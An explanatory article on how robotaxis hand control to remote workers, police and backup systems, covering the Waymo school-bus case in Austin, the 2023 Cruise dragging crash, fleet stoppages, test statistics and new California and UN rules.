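At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and no physical divider, so traffic both ways had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

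The Waymo car asked a remote agent, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the agent answered, another vehicle overtook the waiting car and passed the bus. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but nobody crashed.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that a car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo claimed more specifically that its software refuses unsafe path suggestions. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

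The Austin incident disproves the broad claim for Waymo, since the car followed wrong advice and broke the law. The narrower claim may still be true. In Waymo's video, the agent suggested a path, and the car could detect that a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car had requested because its software could not determine it with confidence. The road past the bus may have been physically clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

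An invented calculation shows why a car might accept such an answer. Suppose its network puts the probability that the signals are active at 70 per cent, and that agents are right 98 per cent of the time. Once the agent has answered "No", the probability falls to about 4.5 per cent:

```
              0.70 · 0.02
  ─────────────────────────────────  ≈  0.045
  0.70 · 0.02   +   0.30 · 0.98
```

Software that acted on the more likely possibility would drive on, but software that also accounted for the harm probably would not, since a 4.5 per cent chance of passing a bus while children board is far too high. It could stay stopped and ask a second agent. If that agent also answered "No", and the two made mistakes independently, that chance would drop to about 0.1 per cent. The second request would take a little staff time and hold up the traffic behind.

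An engineer could instead write a rule that the car must never pass a bus while its network classifies the bus's signals as active. But then an agent could not let the car proceed if the network had misclassified a parked bus as a loading one. The NTSB hasn't described how Waymo's software combined the agent's answer with its own estimate.

The NTSB also has not explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The lack of a licence is a less likely explanation, because the agent was not in the Philippines, where Waymo's agents without US licences work. A slow connection is possible, but the median delay from US centres is 150 milliseconds, much less time than a stop arm normally stays out. The agent may also have had a poor view, looked at the wrong vehicle or answered too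 quickly.

Wrong answers can have a longer effect if companies use them for training. Motional told Markey that paths its agents have reviewed can become training data, which should reduce the need for help over time. The network could then learn from a mistaken "No" that nobody corrected. However, Motional reviews its agents' performance, and nothing suggests the Austin answer entered any training data.

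Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do so better than human drivers (in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He added that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. That total is weak evidence of who is safer unless we also know how many school buses each group met. The NTSB is now also investigating a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January case.

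### What the companies refused to disclose

Markey asked the seven companies how many remote assistance sessions their cars had per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions a human changed the car's plan. None of them gave either figure, although their reasons differed.

| Company | Reason or response |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency varies, and the company is confident in its procedures |
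| May Mobility | The rate changes quickly, and companies don't measure it in a standard way, so figures could mislead |
| Motional | Gave the share of requests that involved one type of obstacle, but no overall rate |
| Nuro | Details could create security risks, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | Some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | The figures are trade secrets, and the raw number of requests is not material to how well the software performs |
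| Zoox | Did not address the question in its letter |

May Mobility reasonably objects to comparing companies by how often their cars ask for help. A company whose cars ask for confirmation at every dark signal would have a higher request rate than one whose cars drive through without asking, even if the first company's cars were safer. Waymo's argument is similar, since many of its cars' requests never receive an answer. But both objections are reasons to publish more detail. Companies could report requests, answers and changed plans separately, using definitions set by a regulator.

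The blackout also casts doubt on the claim that raw numbers are immaterial, because the total number of requests, whatever the reason for each, determined whether cars blocked the street. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the figures from the public, but it does not justify withholding them from a regulator that would keep them confidential.

Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper limit on how often agents answer requests for help. If each answer took 20 seconds, as in the invented example, 70 agents working without a pause could give 12,600 answers an hour. The fleet drives about 23,800 miles an hour in total, so the average could not exceed one answer every 1.9 miles. The true rate must be lower, because agents are not always busy, but it could be one every 5 miles or one every 500, which would mean very different levels of dependence on humans.

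Markey's office concluded that no federal standards governed remote assistance and that policymakers should set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, also called for federal regulation and wanted companies to have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. In the invented example, a company would need 180 extra agents at a few minutes' notice, so a workable rule might also have to limit how many cars stay on the road when the agents can't keep up.

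## Stopping safely when no human takes over

A vehicle that gets no answer from a driver or a remote worker has to end its trip by itself. A Level 3 car brakes to a stop if its driver ignores the takeover request. Interiano told Markey that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Choosing a safe manoeuvre is harder at a junction, because the vehicle may already be in the path of other traffic.

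### Where to stop

A car that hasn't reached the stop line can usually stop behind it. The table gives the usual order of preference for a car already inside the junction.

| Choice | What the car must sense | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the crossing | Crossing traffic, people on the far crosswalk and free road beyond | Steering, brakes and acceleration |
| Pull over beyond the junction | All of that, plus the kerb, parked cars and cyclists alongside | Steering, brakes and acceleration |
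| Stop in lane | The lane and the vehicle ahead | Steering and brakes |
| Stop at once | Almost nothing | Brakes |

To cross the junction or pull over, a car needs nearly everything it needs for normal driving, so a car with failing sensors may have only the last two choices left. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the main software store a path for the next few seconds, which a backup system can follow if the main software fails, but the stored path won't account for a cyclist who appears after the failure.

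Stopping inside the junction is a poor choice because the car becomes an obstacle. In an invented example, a camera fails when the front of a 5-metre-long car is 8 metres into a 20-metre junction and the car is moving at 5 m/s. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s², it stops 13 metres in, across a lane of crossing traffic. If it continues at the same speed, it clears the junction in 3.4 seconds. A driver approaching on the crossing road at 50 km/h needs about 37 metres to stop, assuming she takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If she is closer than that when the car blocks her lane, she has to swerve or hit it. The stationary car also hides pedestrians from other drivers.

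Where the car should stop depends on why it is stopping. After hitting a person, it should stop at once and stay there, even in the middle of a junction.

### How Cruise's cars chose a manoeuvre

In a 2022 safety report, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, published a scheme that ranks equipment failures by how much driving ability the car has left. The scheme also appears in a crash analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

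| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless | Carries on until the end of its shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, but tolerably | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Something that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a secondary system and steers out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
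| 5 | The whole main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

In the last three states, the car parks with its hazard lights on and a crew collects it. In state 5, a car in the middle of a junction would stop there because it could no longer steer out.

Engineers usually hard-code a scheme like this. They list the faults, assign each one a state, and link each state to a manoeuvre. The vehicle may still need learned software to carry out the manoeuvre, for example to find a free space by the kerb.

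Cruise had a separate protocol for collisions. The software estimated how severe an impact was, partly from what the car had hit and which side was struck, then chose a response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car would pull out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others.

### What the backup needs

Even in state 5, something must be able to apply the brakes after the main driving system has failed. In an ordinary car the driver can press the pedal, but a driverless car needs a second set of equipment that still works after the original fault.

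A backup computer needs its own connections to the brakes, the steering and some of the sensors. It also has to detect when the main computer has failed, so engineers often have the main computer send it a regular signal. If the signal is due every 20 milliseconds and the backup takes over after five are missed, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

The brakes need a second actuator, the device that applies them, because a working computer can't stop the car through a broken one. This second actuator may be weaker. From 50 km/h, a car stops in about 16 metres at 6 m/s² but needs 32 metres at 3 m/s². If the main brakes fail 25 metres before the stop line, the weaker ones bring the car to rest 7 metres past it, inside the junction. The software therefore has to take account of which brakes still work before it selects a manoeuvre. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

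Two computers and two brake actuators can all fail together if they draw power through the same cable. The backup computer and actuator need a separate power supply that lasts long enough to stop the car, hold it still and run the hazard lights.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A car with working equipment can still fail to stop safely if its software selects the wrong manoeuvre. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

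The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
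| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet) |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Just before the impact, only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It treated this as less severe than a frontal impact, so the car began an "outermost lane stop", a move to the edge of the road, when it should have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

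The software made this choice because it was wrong about her position, not because it failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The protocol treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it already allowed for the possibility that the car had hit someone. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and might have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

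Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The stopping routine ran as designed, but it relied on an incorrect assessment of what had happened. The software never identified that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The dragging ended because a check on the wheels detected a problem. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. He also points out that the check triggered a gradual stop, which took three seconds. Hard braking could have stopped the car in about 0.6 seconds, even from 7.7 mph, its top speed during the manoeuvre.

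Exponent and Koopman differ over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Koopman stresses that the car had accelerated towards her while she was in a crosswalk, although California law requires drivers to slow down. Koopman also argues that braking as soon as she landed in the car's lane would have prevented the contact. They agree about the car's second movement. Exponent wrote that an attentive human would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

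### Waiting before moving again

The car requested remote help but did not wait for an answer. It was already pulling over when workers in Arizona connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to months of complaints about its cars blocking lanes. He acknowledges that this is a guess, since the investigators gave no reason beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition.

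He argues that a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. A written rule could be broader and make the car wait after contact with anything that isn't a vehicle, wherever the software locates the impact. The car would then block lanes more often, because it would also wait after hitting a traffic cone. If 1 in 500 such contacts left a person trapped and a worker needed two minutes to check each one, the rule would block lanes for about 17 hours in total for every trapped person it protected. These figures are invented, but the delay would be justified even if it were several times longer.

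Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The filing doesn't specify whether engineers changed the rule for side impacts or how the software located them. Locating the impact more accurately would have corrected the car's response in this crash, but a stricter rule would also protect people when the estimated location is wrong. When it acknowledged the recall, NHTSA wrote that additional movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

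California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had played or tried to play the full video to officials but had not pointed out the car's second movement. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

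### When police have to move the car

A car that remains stopped can also cause trouble, as several Waymo cases in 2025 and 2026 show. On 30 August 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in California, closing the highway in both directions. Officers escorted stranded southbound drivers the wrong way back to an exit, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). Mountain View Voice reported that one of the stranded vehicles, a Waymo with a passenger in the back, at first tried to keep driving south.

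Waymo's remote agents could not get the car out. An employee called 911 and asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for the passenger, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. A highway patrol officer drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, Blasting News (2026) reports. Software should normally refuse to drive the wrong way down a motorway, even on an officer's instructions, so the car's caution was understandable, but it left the police with a vehicle to move during a fire.

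TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to take control of a Waymo and move it. In another, during the response to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a stopped Waymo briefly got in the way of an ambulance, and a police officer drove it into a parking garage. A spokesperson for the ambulance service told Axios that the incident had no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cites the case as evidence of the limits of remote supervision, since Waymo's agents can advise a car but can't drive it away.

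Self-driving cars can also get stuck when there is no emergency. *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* (Wilson, 2026) describes a video, posted on 20 May 2026, in which a driver waited behind two stationary Waymos through ten green lights and then called 911. The video does not establish why the cars did not move.

At San Francisco's hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that police and firefighters were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. In testimony that Futurism quoted, she said they were having to move the cars themselves, which she considered unsustainable.

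Waymo replied that it had trained more than 30,000 emergency responders worldwide to deal with its cars and had increased its capacity to bring in extra staff during a crisis. It also has its own roadside team and local towing partners, but it declined to say how often it needs them. On a help page for passengers, Waymo promises that its roadside team will reach a stopped car "within a few minutes".

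The Austin case suggests that training helps officers move a car faster, but it doesn't answer Carroll's objection that officers are doing the company's work. We can't tell from the six cases how common this is, because TechCrunch counted only those it could find and Waymo has published no total. A company could answer the objection by reporting how many cars it recovered itself, how many it left to emergency services, and how long each recovery took.

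### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, just over three months after the San Francisco blackout, many cars in another robotaxi fleet stopped at once on roads across Wuhan. They belonged to Apollo Go, which is run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers to the scene along with Apollo Go's staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) quotes a police statement that cars had "stopped in the middle of the road, unable to move".

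A traffic officer told The Express Tribune (2026) that at least 100 vehicles were affected. Police reported no injuries. The officer also said the doors could be opened but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

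Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and were still investigating the next day. That phrase could cover a failed server, a bad software update or a lost connection, so it is unclear whether the software had selected a stop in lane or the cars could no longer do anything else. Either way, stopping in a live lane was not safe for the people inside. Koopman notes that a minimal risk condition doesn't have to be the least risky option available.

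### One cautious car and a blocked city

For a single car with a fault, stopping is usually sensible because the car is no longer moving towards anyone and the traffic behind can often get round it. This may not be true when one cause stops many cars, because each car's software accounts only for that car's own risk.

Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Suppose each car in a fleet of that size stops for a fault once every 500 hours of driving, and 20 recovery crews need 15 minutes per car (these figures are invented). Two cars would stop each hour, and the crews could easily keep up. If a shared failure stopped all 1,000 at once, they would need 12.5 hours to clear them, and a fire engine might meet several stopped cars on one journey. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis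 could put lives at risk in this way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Separate rules for cars that have hit a person and cars that have lost their connection would be better than making every car less cautious. Engineers can make staying still the default after contact with a person. Cruise's car stopped in the lane for a twentieth of a second before it moved off, and it would have done far less harm by staying there. After a lost connection, the default can be to pull over to the kerb, because the car has hit nobody, its sensors and brakes still work, and it can usually clear the junction and park without help. The rules will still fail if the software confuses one case with the other.

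Companies can also make shared failures less likely, for example by installing a software update on a few dozen cars before the rest, but some will still happen. In a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes a proposal he and Matt Wansley made for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote workers and recovery crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. They want local officials to take part because those officials are often among the best informed about such problems but have little power over the companies. In San Francisco, for example, the city runs the fire engines that robotaxis can block, but the state issues the robotaxis' permits.

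## Testing and measuring handovers

A company can stage a lost connection or a police officer hidden from view on a test track before its cars encounter either in traffic. Each test needs written pass criteria in advance, because engineers may consider a car careful for stopping to request help when the driver behind it thinks it is stuck.

### A test plan for one junction

The plan below is for a robotaxi at a four-way junction with traffic lights. If the lights lose power, the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop. The numbers are illustrative.

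| Scenario | Expected behaviour | Pass condition | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous arrival: the lights are dark and four cars stop within 0.2 seconds of one another | The car waits, creeps if nobody moves, and takes a turn | It crosses within 30 seconds, and nobody else has to brake sharply | Each vehicle's arrival time and place in the queue |
| Dark signal | The car stops, then follows the order of arrival or asks for confirmation | It always stops fully, and never enters while it still needs an answer | The signal state the software detected, and the times of any request and answer |
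| Officer directing traffic against the lights | The car obeys the officer | It never moves against her signal, and within 10 seconds of her wave it either goes or asks for help | Video of the gesture, and how the software classified it |
| Officer hidden from view by a passing lorry | The car keeps to her last instruction | It stays still until she or a remote worker releases it | The last instruction, and what released the car |
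| Blocked exit | The car waits before the junction | No part of it is in the junction when the lights change | The free space it measured on the far side |
| Lost connection during a request | The car crosses if it can do so without help, and otherwise waits behind the line or parks | It never stops inside the junction | When the connection failed, and where the car chose to stop |

A car could pass some of these tests by never moving. Testers should therefore add a version of the hidden-officer test in which she walks away while the lorry blocks the car's view, and require the car to contact a remote worker within, say, 30 seconds. They should also vary how long the lorry hides her, since a car may hold still for 5 seconds but set off after 20. Some runs should include a vehicle that emerges from behind an obstruction, because Waymo's recall 26E087 followed such a crash.

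The record should start well before the trigger. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a data recorder that covers the 30 seconds before a collision. If an officer signalled a car to stop 40 seconds before it moved off and crashed, the signal would fall outside that period. Interiano told Markey that Aurora starts recording a remote session when a worker opens the assistance tool. If nobody opened the tool after a request, there would be no session recording, although the truck might log the request separately.

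### Testing the requests and the answers

To find cases where the car should have asked for help but didn't, testers need scenes in which they already know what it should do. They might stage 300 crossings in which an officer uses gestures that are rare in the training data. The car passes if it obeys the officer or asks for help, and testers record a missed request if it does neither.

Needless requests for help are easier to collect but harder to judge, because nobody knows what the car would have done on its own. Engineers can replay each request in a simulator with the request function switched off. If the car crosses the junction correctly in 99 of 100 slightly altered replays, it probably didn't need help.

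To test how the car handles slow answers, testers can delay the worker's reply by 5, 30 and 120 seconds, and in some runs never send it. They should also change the scene during the delay. For example, an officer might wave the car forward, prompting the worker to enter "go", and then raise her hand before the answer arrives. The car should reject the outdated answer. The equivalent test for a Level 3 car delays the driver's takeover. Some people in unhurried experiments took more than 25 seconds to resume control, so a test that used only the average takeover time would miss the cases in which the car has to stop by itself.

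To test how the car handles wrong answers, a tester plays the remote worker and makes deliberate mistakes. Some should be unsafe paths, such as one through a cyclist, which the car can check against its sensors. Others should be wrong answers to factual questions, like the "No" that sent a Waymo car past a loading school bus in Austin. For these, the test might require the car to ask a second worker whenever a wrong "go" could endanger someone.

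None of these tests would have revealed the backlog in San Francisco, because they involve one car at a time. A company also needs to simulate a blackout across its whole fleet, with the number of workers it actually has on duty. The pass condition should limit the longest wait as well as the average.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car goes through a test many times without a failure. If each run independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

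```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05     which gives     p ≈ 3 / n

p   95% upper bound on the failure rate
n   number of independent trials, none of which failed
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 100, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need roughly 47,000 trials with no second failure. If a track crew can stage ten encounters with an officer in an hour, 30,000 encounters would take 3,000 hours.

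A simulator can run 30,000 replays overnight, but replays of one scene are evidence only about that scene. The positions, gestures and timing have to vary as they do on real roads. Any error in how the simulator represents a raised hand also affects every run. A new software release weakens the evidence too, because a change made for another purpose can alter the behaviour at the junction. This happened when Waymo updated its prediction software in August 2025.

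If the 7,000 dark-signal crossings that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco blackout had been independent trials without a failure, the bound would be about 1 in 2,300. But the crossings took place on one day, in one city and largely on the same software, and many cars must have crossed the same junctions. A fault at one junction could therefore affect dozens of crossings. Statisticians allow for such grouping by calculating a smaller, effective number of trials:

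```
n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

m   crossings at each junction
r   how alike the results at one junction are, from 0 to 1
```

If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly over 100 junctions and r were 0.1, the effective number of independent crossings would be about 890, and the bound would rise to about 1 in 300. Even this correction treats the junctions as independent, though all the cars relied on the same group of remote workers and the same mobile networks. The evening was close to a single trial of whether Waymo could manage a citywide power cut, and the long stoppages show that it did not go smoothly.

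### What California's disengagement reports counted

For about a decade, the best-known public data on handovers came from the disengagement reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed with California every year. For each disengagement, the company gave the date, the type of road, who ended automated driving, and the cause in its own words. The road types included streets and freeways but not junctions, so anyone who wanted a figure for junctions had to search the written descriptions, and companies described similar events differently.

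In the year to November 2023, Waymo reported 212 disengagements in about 3.67 million miles of testing with a driver, or one every 17,311 miles. Zoox reported four in about 710,000 miles, or one every 177,602 miles. This tenfold difference isn't a reliable measure of software quality, because one company may test on harder streets, try out less finished software or tell its drivers to take over earlier. For example, a company whose drivers take over whenever they see a police officer would report a worse rate than one whose drivers wait for a mistake, even though it is more careful. Zoox's rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four disengagements. Its true average could plausibly have been anywhere from one every 69,000 miles or so to one every 650,000.

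As well as leaving out remote advice, the reports covered only testing, so Waymo's commercial driverless trips weren't in them.

### What California requires now

California abolished its disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports covered any deactivation of automated driving, including routine and precautionary ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies that test with a driver now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. The new rules also require reports on immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, and more detail on collisions, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's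 *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the exact duties depend on the type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

The table applies the definitions to events at a junction.

| Event | Old disengagement report | Rules adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A test driver takes over as a precaution | Counted | Not a system failure |
| A camera fails and the test driver takes over | Counted | A system failure, if the car could not drive reliably without the camera |
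| The software misreads an officer's signal and the test driver takes over | Counted | Unclear |
| A robotaxi on a commercial trip gets stuck and an officer drives it away | Not covered | Probably an immobilisation |
| A remote worker gives advice and the car drives on | Not counted | Not among the events the DMV lists |

The third row matters most for handovers. When software misreads a gesture, every component may be working as designed, so a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV could reply that the system's driving was degraded. Under the old rules, the company had to report the takeover either way. The new definition excludes many trivial events, but may also exclude the mistakes most useful to study.

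The rules set standards for remote drivers and assistants, including licensing and training. Companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, which addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the blackout. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026. Since then, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

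Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to self-driving cars, and the company then has two minutes from their message to instruct its fleet to leave. A car stuck behind a fire engine could receive the instruction in time and still be there half an hour later, so a useful test would measure when the last car left.

Before it can apply to deploy ordinary-sized cars commercially, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. That is little evidence about rare scenes. If a car met an officer directing traffic once every 5,000 miles (an invented rate), it would have ten such encounters in each phase. Ten clean encounters leave an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure rate. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

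The company must therefore rely on other tests to complete its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The California DMV asks for a description of how the evidence supports that argument but does not require all of the evidence. In *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, the DMV also asked companies to describe how their systems detect and respond to emergency workers.

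### Crashes at junctions

The best published evidence on junction crashes favours Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. It matches the human figures to the places and types of road where Waymo operated, and its data run to the end of January 2025.

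| Crashes between vehicles at junctions | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| An airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |

Waymo had about 4 injury crashes of this type (interval 1 to 13) for every 100 that human drivers would have had. This type accounted for the largest total reduction of the 11 crash types in the study.

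The researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, but the crash data came from reports that federal law requires. Human drivers often fail to report minor crashes, so the injury comparison depends partly on how well the researchers corrected for this. The airbag result is less affected, because people are less likely to leave such a serious crash unreported. Some critics would prefer a comparison with sober, attentive drivers in new cars, a harder standard than the average driver.

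None of these objections comes close to explaining a 96 per cent reduction. It is less certain that the result still holds for Waymo's current fleet, which has grown to more than 4,000 vehicles and drives in more cities. The study also covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's vehicles had driven 56.7 million miles with no deaths, the upper bound on their rate would be about 5.3 per 100 million miles.

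Waymo has since claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes on its driverless trips than human drivers have (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These are the company's own figures, and they combine all locations.

Raw crash counts don't account for miles driven or fault. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes on California's dashboard for 2026 by 19 November, but a company that does most of the driverless driving will have most of the crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

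A low crash rate doesn't measure how often humans helped. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have two crashes in a million junction crossings. Remote workers corrected the first company's cars 5,000 times and the second company's 50 times. If one in ten of those corrections prevented a crash, the first company would have had 502 crashes without help and the second only 7. Companies refuse to publish intervention rates, so outsiders can't tell the two apart. Passengers are equally safe with either company on a normal day, but the first depends far more on having enough remote workers during a blackout.

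### Closed lanes and a restriction that failed

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

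The company gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026): the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Engineers have to test these separately because a car that always recognises cones can still drive between them if the software ranks something else as more dangerous.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a construction zone. It began installing the update on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

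The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November in the filing for a further recall, 26E086. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

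Waymo then narrowed the area in which its cars could use freeways. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars entered closed lanes.

This kind of restriction is hard-coded and leaves the driving software unchanged, so it protects road workers only if it excludes every closure the cars might meet. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the three cars were inside the permitted area or had not received the restriction. Testers would need to compare the permitted roads with current closures and confirm that each car had received the new limits.

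A few days without incidents would not have shown that the restriction worked. There had been eight incidents in 37 days, and at that rate there was a roughly even chance of none in the next three days (e^(−3 × 8/37) ≈ 0.52), even if the restriction had no effect. Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen, and longer if incidents tend to cluster, as they did on 5 November.

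The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Rules adopted in April let the department restrict where a company operates. The department told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

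The Straits Times reports that on 20 November Waymo was still working on a remedy for recall 26E086. The ban remains until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. That condition does not specify how many closed lanes the vehicles would have to handle correctly.

### What the UN and US rules ask for

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The new regulation requires the manufacturer to build a safety case, whereas UN Regulation 157 sets fixed time limits, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft that a UN working party approved in January set no single performance figure for every system to reach, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

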